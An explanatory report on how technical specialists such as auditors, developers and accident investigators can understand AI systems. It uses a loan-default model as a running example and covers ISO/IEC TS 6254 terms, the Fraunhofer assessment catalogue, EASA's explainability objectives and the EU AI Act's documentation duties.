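# Making AI systems understandable to technical specialists

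## What it means for specialists to understand an AI system

An AI system is comprehensible to specialists when they can understand how it works, how it behaves and why it gave a particular output, well enough to validate it, find its faults and investigate its failures. Specialists are people trained in how to build or test AI systems, such as developers, evaluators, auditors, certifiers and accident investigators. A doctor or pilot who works with an AI system is a domain expert, who knows the field where the system is used but not the technology. A lay user uses the system or is affected by its results, but has no training in either the field or the technology.

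An invented example helps distinguish the three objects of understanding. A bank has a model that estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default. The model estimates a 10% risk for a reference applicant, whom the bank uses for comparison, and a 42% risk for one real applicant. The two differ in three ways: the real applicant has high debt, a record of late payments and a short employment history.

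*Functioning* covers how the system is built and how it turns an input into an output. For the bank's model, that means which facts about the applicant go in, what kind of model processes them and what the bank's software does with the resulting number. *Behaviour* is the pattern of what the system does over many inputs or over a long task. This includes whether the bank model's estimate rises steadily with debt, and whether applicants with short employment default as often as the model predicts. An *output* is what the system returns for one input. Understanding the output here means knowing why this applicant got 42% when the reference applicant got 10%.

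Understanding one of these does not mean understanding the others. The engineer who built the model may know its design thoroughly but be unable to explain the 42%, and an auditor who can explain the 42% correctly may not know that the model makes serious errors for some other group of applicants. Anyone who claims that specialists understand a system has to say which of these the specialists understand.

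### The terms in the international specification

In September 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly published TS 6254, a technical specification on AI explainability that defines the main terms (ISO/IEC, 2025). Shortened versions of five definitions follow.

| Term | Definition in TS 6254 | In the loan model |
|---|---|---|
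| Explainability | The property of an AI system that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for its behaviour | An auditor can find out why the estimate is 42% |
| Transparency | The property that appropriate information about the system reaches the relevant stakeholders | The auditor receives the data sources, the design choices and the known limits |
| Behaviour | Any observable effect of the decision process, from one decision to a statistical property of all decisions | The 42%, and equally the spread of estimates over all applicants |
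| Explanation | A rationale or a justification, put into a form that people can understand | A note on why the applicant got 42% |
| Simulatability | People's ability to take the information provided, apply the criteria in their heads and arrive at the output | The auditor reaches 42% unaided from the model's rules |

A draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 has the same wording for all five definitions as the published edition, so definitions taken from the draft still hold. Both versions trace the definition of transparency to an older vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. The published edition's source note adds that the wording changed from information "made available" to stakeholders in ISO/IEC 22989 to information "communicated" to them in TS 6254. Documentation on a server that nobody visits might satisfy the older wording but would hardly satisfy the new one.

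TS 6254 treats explainability and transparency as separate properties, and a system can have one without the other. The bank may give the auditor every document it owns, and the auditor may still not understand the 42%. Explainability also depends on the audience. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, goes further and treats whether a text or diagram is an explanation at all as depending partly on the learner's existing knowledge, goals and situation.

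ISO/IEC's definition of "behaviour" is wide enough to include a single decision. For practical work it is better to keep the word for the pattern over many inputs and to call the answer to one input an "output", because evidence about either is weak evidence about the other.

Other documents use these words differently. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue for developers and auditors from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis, uses "transparency" to mean that a human can fully or partly understand how an application works and decides. That is close to what ISO/IEC calls explainability. The catalogue reserves "explainability" for single predictions and "interpretability" for the model as a whole, a distinction ISO/IEC does not make. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* (Genovesi, Haimerl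 and colleagues) compared seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the EU AI Act, and found no two with a fully compatible idea of transparency. Research papers are often no clearer. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviewed 105 studies and found a definition of explainability, explicit or implicit, in only 56. A requirement that a system "shall be transparent" can therefore mean a set of documents to the supplier and an account of the system's reasons to the auditor, so it is safer to specify the property wanted.

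### Rationale and justification

Under TS 6254, an explanation can express either a *rationale* or a *justification*, and for specialists the choice between them matters more than any other point in the vocabulary. A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision, or the analysis of that information. For a single decision, it identifies causes that affected the decision process. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision over the alternatives, with no assumption about what affected the process. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same distinction, saying that a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made.

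A loan officer might justify the 42% estimate by writing that, in any bank's experience, high debt, late payments and short employment are ample grounds for a high estimate. That justification may be good, but it would read just as well if a fault in the data pipeline had wiped out the debt and payment records and short employment alone had raised the estimate from 10% to 42%. Only a rationale would lead anyone to the fault, because it would list short employment as the sole cause of the increase.

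ISO/IEC gives three examples of what explainability is for: identifying the causes of an incorrect decision, making sure that a decision was taken for the right reasons, and strengthening confidence in the system. The first two require a rationale. A justification can serve the third, but it can also strengthen confidence in a system that reached its output for the wrong reasons. The problem predates machine learning. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, many early expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, explained themselves by putting the rules into words. Users found this of little help, and developers turned to justifications, which researchers argued led people to adopt the systems more readily. The review warns that heavy reliance on justification can turn into persuasion.

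Developers have a further reason to want the rationale, because they can change the system. ISO/IEC notes that explanations are more useful to developers when they refer to the system's characteristics and inner workings, even if an end user could not understand them. Because TS 6254 counts both rationales and justifications as "explanations", a supplier can meet the definition without providing a rationale, so a specialist who needs one has to ask for it specifically.

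### What specialists want the understanding for

One risk area in the Fraunhofer catalogue is transparency for experts. Poretschkin and colleagues give it four purposes: to make decisions transparent, to make outputs plausible, to test the inherent "logic" of the application, and to uncover possible causes of error and systematic weaknesses of the model.

Making a decision transparent means tracing how the system reached it. The catalogue's example is the pedestrian detector in a self-driving car, whose decisions investigators may have to follow closely after an accident. At the bank, it would mean tracing how the system reached the 42%.

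Making an output plausible means checking it against something specialists already trust. For a model that forecasts floods, Poretschkin and colleagues suggest corroborating the outputs with simple physical relationships. The loan model has no equivalent physical relationships, but a credit analyst could confirm that more debt ought to mean more risk. This is the only one of the four purposes that a justification could serve by itself, and it is correspondingly weak because a plausible output may still have come about for the wrong reason.

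Testing the inner logic means checking how a system generally gets from inputs to outputs. With a loan model, for example, experts would check whether it uses late payments as a sign of risk in themselves or only as a stand-in for something else in the bank's records. To find the causes of errors, experts start from one failure and check how far it extends. In the catalogue's example, a detector misses a person in a red sweater, so the experts search the data for similar images and test whether it misses those people too. If it does, the failure is part of a pattern in the detector's behaviour.

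In the catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues write that experts in safety-critical settings need not be able to predict every output, but that the system's general behaviour must be explainable, traceable and documented during both development and operation. They also concede that total transparency may be unachievable for a complex application. Simulatability in ISO/IEC's sense is therefore a stricter property than most specialists will need, or ever get, from a large model.

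### Why access to the parameters is not enough

Specialists may still not understand a system after its owner lets them look inside. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the scale and character of machine learning. Access removes the first and training removes the second, but the third remains. ISO/IEC similarly gives "black box" two meanings: a *closed* box reveals only its outputs, while an *opaque* box has no structure that a person could read and follow, even if its owner shares it freely.

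Neural networks show most clearly that specialists can inspect every part of a system without understanding how it works. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic, and training sets the numbers, called weights or parameters, that govern the arithmetic. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students understand those lines, and every weight and operation is open to view after training. Yet the paper could not explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. Nobody wrote the procedure the network follows, which developed during training. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes such a network's logic as formally precise but still "largely semantically unintelligible".

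If the loan model is a neural network, a specialist with the weights, the applicant's record and enough time could redo the whole calculation and get 42%. This would confirm that the computer's arithmetic was correct, but it wouldn't explain why the figure is 42% rather than 10%.

An AI system can be hard to understand because it is too large or because its parts have no meaning that a person can recognize. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, can grow too large for anyone to understand as a whole, but each branch still tests a condition that a person can read, such as whether a loan applicant has paid late. By contrast, a single weight deep inside a neural network usually corresponds to nothing that a loan officer or an engineer could name.

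*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) takes a test of understanding from the philosophy of science. A scientist has *pragmatic understanding* of a system if she can recognise the characteristic consequences of its description without exact calculation and can intervene in the system successfully. The paper applies this test to how networks learn and finds that researchers have a complete description of the process but only a limited pragmatic understanding of it. The test also applies to trained systems. An engineer who understands the loan model should be able to say roughly what would happen to the 42% if the applicant paid off the debt, and to change the model so that it treats debt differently.

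She may also have to explain why the model treats debt as it does. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity. One concerns why a network gives a particular output for a particular input, and the other concerns why training gave the parameters their values. An investigator who learns that late payments drove the 42% has dealt with the first kind, but she would need other records to determine whether the training data justified giving them so much weight.

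*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* also describes an opposing view, that nobody needs to understand the inner workings of a black box to establish that it is reliable. This view has considerable merit where behaviour is concerned. If several years of the bank's estimates match actual defaults, the bank has real evidence about the model without having examined its inner workings. But the comparison doesn't explain the 42%, and when the estimates stop matching the defaults, it offers little help in finding out why.

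### Kinds of explanation, and how good they are

A *local* explanation accounts for one output, such as the 42%. A *global* explanation describes how the model produces its outputs in general, for example by listing the rules it applies. Both kinds often take the form of *attributions*, which are scores for how much each item contributed. An item may be an *input factor*, a piece of information given to the model, such as the applicant's debt, or an *internal feature*, a pattern of activity inside a neural network that corresponds to something a person can name. Many researchers use "feature" for both, which causes a lot of confusion.

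An *inherently interpretable* model has a structure that a person can read and follow. Poretschkin and colleagues' examples include decision trees and linear regression, which multiplies each input factor by a weight and adds up the results. They add that a linear model is interpretable only if its input factors are too. According to ISO/IEC, a structure with millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible. For other models, specialists rely on *post hoc* explanations, which they build by analysing the model after training. They can also use this method on interpretable models, but there is less need for it.

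*Fidelity*, which many authors call faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the system does. It can be judged by results or by mechanism. Poretschkin and colleagues judge it by results, and want the smallest possible gap between the prediction that the explanation suggests and the one that the system makes. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) judges it by how precisely the explanation describes the internal processes behind the result. An explanation can do well by the first standard and badly by the second. Suppose a specialist approximates the loan model with a simple rule that uses only debt and comes close to the model's estimate for nearly everyone, while the model itself works from late payments, which are correlated with debt in this bank's records. The rule is good enough for forecasting the model's estimates, at least while that correlation holds, but a developer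 who relied on it to repair the model would start in the wrong place. *What is an intelligent system?* leaves the judgement of fidelity to the developer, as the person who knows the internal processes. Developers often do not know the internal processes of a trained neural network, so fidelity needs tests of its own.

*Stability* is the degree to which similar cases receive similar explanations. Two applicants with nearly the same debt, payment record and time in employment should get nearly the same explanation. If they don't, the explanation method may be picking up noise. Stability alone proves little, since a method that attributed every high estimate to debt would be perfectly stable. It can also conflict with fidelity. If the model reacts sharply to a trivial difference between two applicants, faithful explanations of the two results must also differ sharply. A method that smoothed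 away the difference would hide the fault the specialist is looking for.

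## How explanation for specialists differs from explanation for lay users

An explanation of the loan applicant's 42% estimate may go to an auditor examining the model, a credit analyst deciding on the loan, or the applicant. All three may ask why the estimate is 42%, but they will use the answer differently. The auditor may send the model back for repair, the analyst may approve the loan anyway, and the applicant may correct a mistake in the record or pay off some debt. Most other differences between the audiences come from how they use the answer.

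| | Specialist (the auditor) | Domain expert (the credit analyst) | Lay user (the applicant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the model reach 42% in the way it should, and would it treat similar applicants the same way? | Does 42% make sense for this person, and should I rely on it? | Why is my risk so high, and can I do anything about it? |
| Action that follows | Approve, repair, restrict or withdraw the model | Follow the estimate, override it or ask for more documents | Correct the record, change something, appeal or accept |
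| Depth | Everything from the training data to the calculation | The input factors that mattered and the model's known limits | The main reasons in this one case |
| Vocabulary | Machine learning and statistics | Lending | Everyday words |
| Time available | Days or weeks | Minutes | Minutes, usually once |
| Access to internals | As much as the owner will give | Rarely any | None |
| Tolerance of incompleteness | Low, because the missing part may contain the fault | Moderate, if the omissions would not change the decision | High, if the reasons given are the true ones |

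Specialists differ from lay users most sharply in being less willing to accept an incomplete explanation. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020), a literature review, summarises research showing that people usually ask each other why one thing happened rather than another, and don't expect to hear the complete cause. A letter that gives the applicant a few reasons why the estimate is 42% rather than 10% suits this habit well. But whoever chooses the reasons must already know which causes mattered to choose them well. The auditor is usually trying to find that out, so the bank's selection is of limited use to her.

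Domain experts may know things that technical specialists don't. The credit analyst may know nothing about machine learning and still notice something the auditor would miss, such as that all the late payments date from a month when the bank's own payment system was down. She needs to see the facts the model used in a form she can compare with what she knows. The best format also depends on the task. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022) reports a recommendation that immigration systems explain themselves in both text and images, because the decision requires careful checking of personal details, travel plans and photographs. Some domain experts also have far less time than the analyst, such as a pilot who may have to act on an explanation within seconds.

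### Three explanations of the same score

The bank might write to the applicant:

> We estimate a 42% risk that you would not repay this loan, compared with 10% for the applicant we use as a reference. Your risk is higher because you already owe a lot, have paid late in the past and have not been in work for long. If any of this is wrong, you can tell us and we will run the estimate again.

The applicant can act on this letter, at least to correct an error. It leaves out how much each reason counted, so the applicant cannot tell whether paying off debt would help more than staying in work for another year. It also leaves out how often the model is wrong. The most serious omission is any evidence that the three reasons are a rationale and not just a justification. The applicant has no means of telling, so the letter is only as good as the specialist work behind it. (Whether it would meet the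 bank's legal duties is a separate question.)

The credit analyst might see this beside the application:

> The applicant's estimated default risk is 42%, compared with 10% for the reference applicant. High debt, late payments and short employment each raise the estimate. The model has no data on why payments were late, so it is worth checking the file for a dispute or a bank error. Extra care is warranted if the applicant is self-employed, because the bank has had few such borrowers.

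This explanation adds two things that the model cannot properly take into account, and both are reasons to override the model. It omits the sizes of the three effects and the method that identified them. The analyst has to trust that the late payments raised the estimate, but she can judge for herself whether they should have.

The auditor's version would be the cover note to a file:

> The model's output is 42%, compared with a baseline of 10% for the reference applicant. The two input records differ in debt, late payments and length of employment. Setting all three to the reference values returns the output to 10%. The attached attributions divide the 32-point difference among the three factors. The file also contains the model version, the record exactly as the model received it, the attribution method and its settings, and the results of repeated runs. We have not yet tested whether the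 model responds to late payments themselves or to something correlated with them.

The auditor can repeat this work and dispute it, which neither of the other readers can do. The last sentence usefully identifies an open question for her, but in a letter to the applicant it would only cause alarm. Even this version leaves out a lot, including how training gave late payments their influence and how the model treats anyone else. It also does not advise the applicant or help the analyst decide whether the loan is a good idea.

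### Where two schemes draw the line

The Fraunhofer catalogue divides audiences by their relation to the system. Under transparency, Poretschkin and colleagues have one risk area for users and affected persons and another for experts, whose four purposes the previous section described. Each area has its own risk analysis, criteria, measures and overall assessment. An assessor could therefore rate a bank well on its letters to applicants and badly on what it gives its auditors. A third risk area covers auditability, so good explanations for experts do not show that an outsider could audit the system.

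The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of explainability according to the work people do. *Development and post-operations explainability* is for people who need deep insight into the system, including engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. *Operational explainability* is for people who use the system at work, such as flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. These definitions appear in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), which is non-binding guidance on what the agency expects to require. EASA had already made this distinction in Issue 01, its 2021 guidance for AI that assists people.

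EASA proposes five attributes for operational explainability: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Most of these depend on who receives the explanation and when. Even an accurate explanation would fail on timeliness if it reached a pilot after the manoeuvre, but an accident investigator could still use it a year later.

The two kinds of explanation also apply to different systems. EASA expects to need the development kind for AI at every level of autonomy, with demands that depend mainly on how critical the system is. Its design principles for operational explainability begin one level above the simplest assistance to users, for which it relies on existing rules for interface design. The people who certify a simple tool can therefore need an explanation of it even when its users need no special one.

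EASA also gives different reasons for the two kinds of explanation. It wants operational explanations because users become less aware of the logic behind decisions as systems take over more of them, which can hamper cooperation and reduce trust. EASA adds that explanation is only one influence on trust and that some explanations, such as a warning that the system is malfunctioning, will lower it. For specialists, such a warning is among the most valuable explanations. A supplier that judged its explanations by how much they increased trust would have less reason to provide it.

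Neither scheme matches the three audiences in the table. The Fraunhofer area for users and affected persons groups a doctor who uses a diagnostic system with the patient. EASA's examples of end users are all trained professionals and don't include passengers. Anyone who borrows either scheme for a system like the loan model has to add the distinction between professional users and the people affected. EASA's specialist category may also be too broad. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) counts three kinds of explanation in EASA's scheme, because it separates explanation for developers from explanation for governance and maintenance after operation. Issue 02 combines these, but keeping them apart is useful because a developer can usually run the system again, whereas an investigator depends on what the system recorded at the time. EASA has separate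 rules for this recording.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) gives an example of operational explanation. It concerns a digital twin, a detailed simulation, of UK airspace in which AI agents direct aircraft. Air traffic controllers have to judge whether an agent is working safely, so the agent must show them its plans. The paper proposes displaying these plans in the style of the strips that controllers already use for planning, so they don't need to learn anything about the model. It relies on people's assessments of the agent's planning competence to validate the explanations. Controllers are well placed to judge whether a plan is good, but a specialist would have to test the software separately to find out whether the agent chose its instructions because of the displayed plan.

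### EASA's objectives EXP-01 to EXP-03

Three objectives in Issue 02 set out how a company seeking approval should decide what to explain to specialists. They presuppose *learning assurance*, EASA's term for establishing confidence that a trained system performs as intended. EASA considers explainability impractical without this confidence, but concedes that learning assurance may not reveal enough about the inner design of a complex model such as a neural network.

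EXP-01 requires a list of everyone other than end users who needs explainability at any stage of the system's life. The list must include their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, and any assumptions about their training and skills. For the loan model, it might contain the developers, the bank's validation team, the external auditor and an examiner from the financial regulator. The written assumptions are the most useful part because somebody can check them. If the bank wrongly assumes that the auditor knows how its attribution method works, the file described above will mislead her. Even trained people misuse such tools. The authority's own staff belong on the list too. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask what expertise, documentation, audit access and test evidence they need.

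Under EXP-02, the company describes what each person or group on the list needs to have explained. EASA says the explanations should support at least three goals. The first is to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, which for the bank means showing how debt, late payments and employment lead to an estimate. The second is to detect bias that remains in the trained model. The third is to establish that the system has no unintended behaviours, such as a sudden jump in the estimate when an applicant's debt passes some arbitrary amount. The letter to the loan applicant would contribute almost nothing to these goals. The auditor's file would help with the first, but bias and unintended behaviour show up only across many applicants.

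Under EXP-03, the company then identifies the methods that meet those needs, for the model, its output, or both. Model-level explanations are global and mainly for specialists. Output-level explanations are local, and EASA thinks they could help everyone, including end users, because they can be simpler. The company must make clear which it is explaining.

EASA's examples of methods come from image recognition. Engineers can explain a whole network by visualising the patterns its internal filters respond to, or by searching for the inputs that most strongly activate a part of it. They can explain a single output by approximating the network with a simpler model for inputs close to the one that produced it, or with a saliency map, which highlights the areas of an image that influenced the result. A bank could use a local approximation for the loan model, but a saliency map needs an image.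 EASA offers these methods only as illustrations and sets no pass mark for them. A company could document a method under EXP-03 without showing that the method's explanations match what the model does, although EASA expects research to make further objectives possible.

Two later documents may replace this text. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, lists explainability among the framework's key elements. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement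 learning, and to advanced automation whose human user may be absent during operation.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post on the draft's opening chapters, Issue 03 still separates operational from development explainability and keeps engineers, certifiers and accident investigators in the second group. EASA's announcements of the two documents mention no change to EXP-01, EXP-02 or EXP-03, but they are too short to be good evidence that nothing changed. Anyone preparing for approval should compare the wording and numbering of the objectives in both drafts. Even if the objectives are the same, the extension to advanced automation makes explanation for specialists more important, because when no user is present to receive an explanation, engineers and investigators are the main people left who can find out what the system did.

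### Studies of people with and without AI training

The schemes assume that training changes what people need from an explanation. Ehsan and Riedl saw signs of this in the case study behind *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), where people with technical knowledge of computing differed from those without it in how understandable they found the explanations and how much confidence the explanations gave them. The qualitative data only hinted at this difference, and the paper proposed testing it directly by giving the same explanation to two related groups, such as engineers and passengers of self-driving cars.

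*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI judged robots that explained their actions in different ways. One robot gave reasons in ordinary sentences, another only announced what it was doing, and another displayed the numbers behind its choices. Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, though for different reasons. Both also used explanations in ways the designers had not intended. The study measured how people perceived the explanations, so it cannot show which group understood the robots better. It still gives specialists reason for caution, because an auditor's file consists largely of numbers and a background in AI did not prevent this misplaced trust.

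Asking lay users which explanations they prefer may not show which ones they understand best. In *Visual, textual or hybrid* (2021), Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert gave experts and lay users visual and textual explanations of a model's predictions and tested their understanding. The lay users preferred the visual explanations but did significantly worse with them. They understood more when the pictures were combined with text.

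Preferences also vary with what output people expected. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) describes an earlier experiment with factual explanations, which give the reasons for an output, and counterfactual ones, which describe what would have changed it. Factual explanations suited people when the output matched their expectations, but neither kind seemed appropriate when it did not. This matters for specialists, who mostly start investigating because an output surprised them.

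*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) tested whether personal characteristics affect how people respond to explanations. Participants used a system that flagged inappropriate online comments and explained each decision. Earlier work cited in the paper had found that gender and educational background affected which explanations people preferred and how much they trusted them. In the new study, few characteristics made any difference, and only age and the personality trait of openness were related to how well people actually understood the explanations. This is evidence against tailoring explanations to fine details of the user. It is weaker evidence against separate explanations for specialists, since anyone who can read an offensive comment can follow an explanation of why a system flagged it. None of these experiments asked participants to find a fault in a model or decide whether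 to approve it, so they provide little evidence about how well specialists do their own work with the explanations they receive.

### Can one explanation serve everyone?

The best argument for a single explanation is consistency. If the applicant, the analyst and the auditor all receive the same account of the 42%, the bank cannot give them conflicting accounts, and it has only one to check. EASA's view that output-level explanations could be useful to everyone gives some support to using a single explanation. This may even work for a very simple model. If the bank used a short list of rules, each with a fixed effect on the estimate, all three readers could use the same list, although the auditor would still want the data behind it.

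For anything more complex, the three explanations above show how hard it is to serve everyone with one explanation. The auditor's version would be useless to most applicants, and the applicant's letter contains nothing an auditor could test. In practice, a single explanation also tends to be the developer's. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* repeats a complaint that AI researchers build explanation tools for themselves and not for the intended users. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* found in 2020 that few papers considered different levels of AI literacy, and that the literature gave the impression that users were either developers or lay people, which largely left out domain experts.

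A common reply is that explanations can be layered, with a short account first and more detail for those who ask. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) supports this with a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman, asked why magnets repel each other, said that a proper answer depended on what the interviewer already knew and that each answer could raise further questions without end. On this view, a good explanation is a dialogue that continues until the person is satisfied. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* similarly counts an explanation as complete when the target user has all the information they need, including extra data on demand. Some systems work this way. For example, TalkToModel (2023), by Slack and colleagues, lets people question a model in ordinary language.

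Layers work well when audiences need different levels of detail and different vocabulary. The applicant can stop after the letter, and the analyst can open one more level to see what information the model lacks. Layers work less well when audiences have different questions. The auditor wants to know how the model treats thousands of other people, and more detail about one applicant's 42% won't answer that. The bank also can't open every layer to everyone, because the lower ones may contain other customers' data. A plausible answer may satisfy a specialist before she has found the fault, so she should end her investigation when she has run the tests she planned, rather than when she feels satisfied.

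The bank should write the specialist analysis first and then shorten it for other readers, so that each reason in the applicant's letter corresponds to a result the auditor can check. If the auditor then finds that a pipeline fault had erased the debt and payment records, the bank will know which sentences in the letter were false and which applicants received them. If the bank instead starts with a reassuring letter and adds technical detail afterward, the detail may have no connection to the reasons in the letter.

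## Setting the level of explanation a system must reach

The bank could always add more to the auditor's file on the 42% estimate, such as the training history, explanations of a thousand other estimates or an analysis of every weight, but each addition would cost money and take up the auditor's time. To decide how much is enough, the bank can first name the decisions that specialists have to make about the system, then estimate the harm if they cannot make them, state as objectives what they must be able to understand, and finally turn each objective into a criterion that somebody can test. The order of these steps matters because a supplier that starts from its existing explanation tool will tend to write objectives that the tool already meets.

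### Decisions and harm

Specialists have at least three decisions to make about the loan model. First, the bank's validation team must decide whether it understands the model well enough to approve it. If the model treats debt or late payments wrongly, the developers must decide what to repair. If an applicant disputes an estimate, the auditor must decide whether it came from the approved model using the right record or from a fault in the bank's software.

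To estimate the harm, Poretschkin and colleagues start by rating how much depends on transparency in the system as a whole. The rating is high if nobody could use the system safely or responsibly without transparency, if making up for the lack of it would take an unjustifiable amount of time or money, or if the lack would breach legal or other binding rules. Their example is a medical diagnosis that nobody can trace. The rating is medium if the system stays useful without transparency but takes more work. For instance, if a social network's system blocks an image without marking the offending part, human reviewers need longer to spot its mistakes. The example of a low rating is a door that opens by face recognition. If it confuses two people, a list of the facial features responsible would not help an expert, who can compare the faces directly. The assessor can skip the detailed analysis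 for a system with a low rating.

The rating measures the harm that a missing explanation would add, not how dangerous the system is. In the door example, letting in the wrong person could be very serious, but a missing explanation would add almost no harm.

The loan model falls between medium and high. Poretschkin and colleagues give a medium rating to a company that struggles to answer customers' questions about credit. But the rating would rise to high if the law required transparency that the bank could not provide, so the bank has to find out early what the law requires.

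For systems rated medium or high, the catalogue's requirement RI-01 calls for a risk analysis specific to experts. The assessor estimates the probability and size of the damage that could follow if experts cannot validate the system's outputs or check whether they are plausible. At the bank, an undetected pipeline fault might lead to months of refusals for people who would have repaid. The company then sets objectives, in words, for what experts must be able to interpret, explain or trace.

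Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate these objectives with the pedestrian detector, whose decisions investigators may have to trace after an accident, and the flood model, whose outputs experts can check against simple physics. An error in either system could kill people, but the objectives differ because no simple law predicts whether the detector will recognise a person in a red sweater.

### From objectives to criteria

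An objective such as "investigators can trace the detector's decisions" is too vague to test. The catalogue has two sets of requirements for making it precise. CR-01 covers the explanation method, and CR-02 covers the explanations it produces.

Under CR-01, the company first settles the method's scope and level of detail. It must also decide on depth (whether experts need explanations only of final outputs or also of intermediate results inside the model) and breadth (whether they need an explanation of every output). Finally, it must decide how soon the explanation must arrive and how much the method may cost.

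The pedestrian detector would need a lot of depth and breadth. Any of its outputs might precede an accident, so investigators would have to be able to explain any of them. They might also need intermediate results to learn whether the network failed to register the person at all or registered something and then discarded it. They would have weeks to do this, as long as the car had kept the data. For the flood model, engineers could check a selection of forecasts to see whether more rain upstream leads to a higher predicted water level, which requires only the final outputs. But if forecasters wanted to run this check before issuing a warning, they would need the explanation much faster than the accident investigators would. A system can therefore need a higher level of explanation in one respect and a lower level in another, which a single scale from "low" to "full" explainability would hide.

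CR-02 lists qualities of explanations for the company to consider, including stability and fidelity. Experts must also find the explanations comprehensible, and human testers must confirm that they do. The company should consider whether an explanation's accuracy rises and falls with the model's confidence, and whether each statement in the explanation has a weight showing how certain it is. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a heat map, or saliency map, for an image classifier. Similar images should produce similar heat maps, and distorting an image should reduce both the model's confidence and the strength of the heat map.

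The catalogue also says that companies should prefer numerical criteria to descriptive ones, and must justify any criterion in CR-02 that has no number. They must justify each target value by reference to the objectives. They must also involve people who know the field of use or explain why no such knowledge is necessary. For example, a company might follow medical advice and check a system that analyses blood counts by working out how relevant each measurement was to the output. It must be possible to meet the criteria both separately and all at the same time. Criteria can conflict, since a very detailed explanation may match the model closely but be too complicated for anyone to follow.

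The procedure has one large gap, which is that a company could choose easy targets and meet all of them. Poretschkin and colleagues supply no target values, and a company that misses its own targets has to document the deviation but does not automatically fail. The written justifications are the main protection against easy targets, so an auditor should read them before looking at any results.

### What the EU AI Act requires

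The EU AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk systems, which include certain regulated products (Annex I) and a list of sensitive uses (Annex III). A bank would have to check its loan model against Annex III. Most duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. The *deployer* uses the system. A bank that builds its own model has both roles.

The European Commission's *Article 11* text, updated to July 2026, requires providers to draw up technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess compliance) the information they need for their assessment. Smaller companies may provide it in a simplified form.

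The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of this documentation, much of which a specialist would ask for. For the loan model, the documentation would include the model's general logic, what it was designed to optimise, and the main design choices with the assumptions behind them. It would also include the origin and cleaning of the training data, the model's accuracy for particular groups of people, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. Providers must describe any trade-offs they made to comply, so a bank that gave up some accuracy for a more readable model, or the reverse, would have to say so.

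The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions for use must cover the expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and the known risks. They must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such capacity might argue that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have to show that deployers could interpret the output in some other way.

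This arrangement leaves out some specialists. If the bank bought its model, Article 11 gives an auditor hired by the bank no right to see the provider's file, because she is neither an authority nor a notified body. She will have only the instructions for use unless the bank's contract secures more. Applicants have a separate right under Article 86 of the Act. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, reads it as a right to learn what role the system played in the decision, not why the system produced its output.

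The Act's largest omission is the level of explanation it requires. Article 13 calls for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" without defining either. Schnurr notes that the Act specifies the types of information deployers must receive but not how detailed it must be. He thinks providers may give summaries, partly to protect trade secrets, if deployers can still draw meaningful conclusions from them. Annex IV requires providers to report the metrics they used to measure compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. Providers could report tests of fidelity and comprehension there, but the annex mentions neither.

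The duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already on the market or in service by the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If Annex III covers the loan model and the bank puts it into service before December 2027, the bank could run it for years without producing an Annex IV file. In aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules on AI safety components, so a company seeking EASA's approval will mostly meet those requirements through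 the aviation rules.

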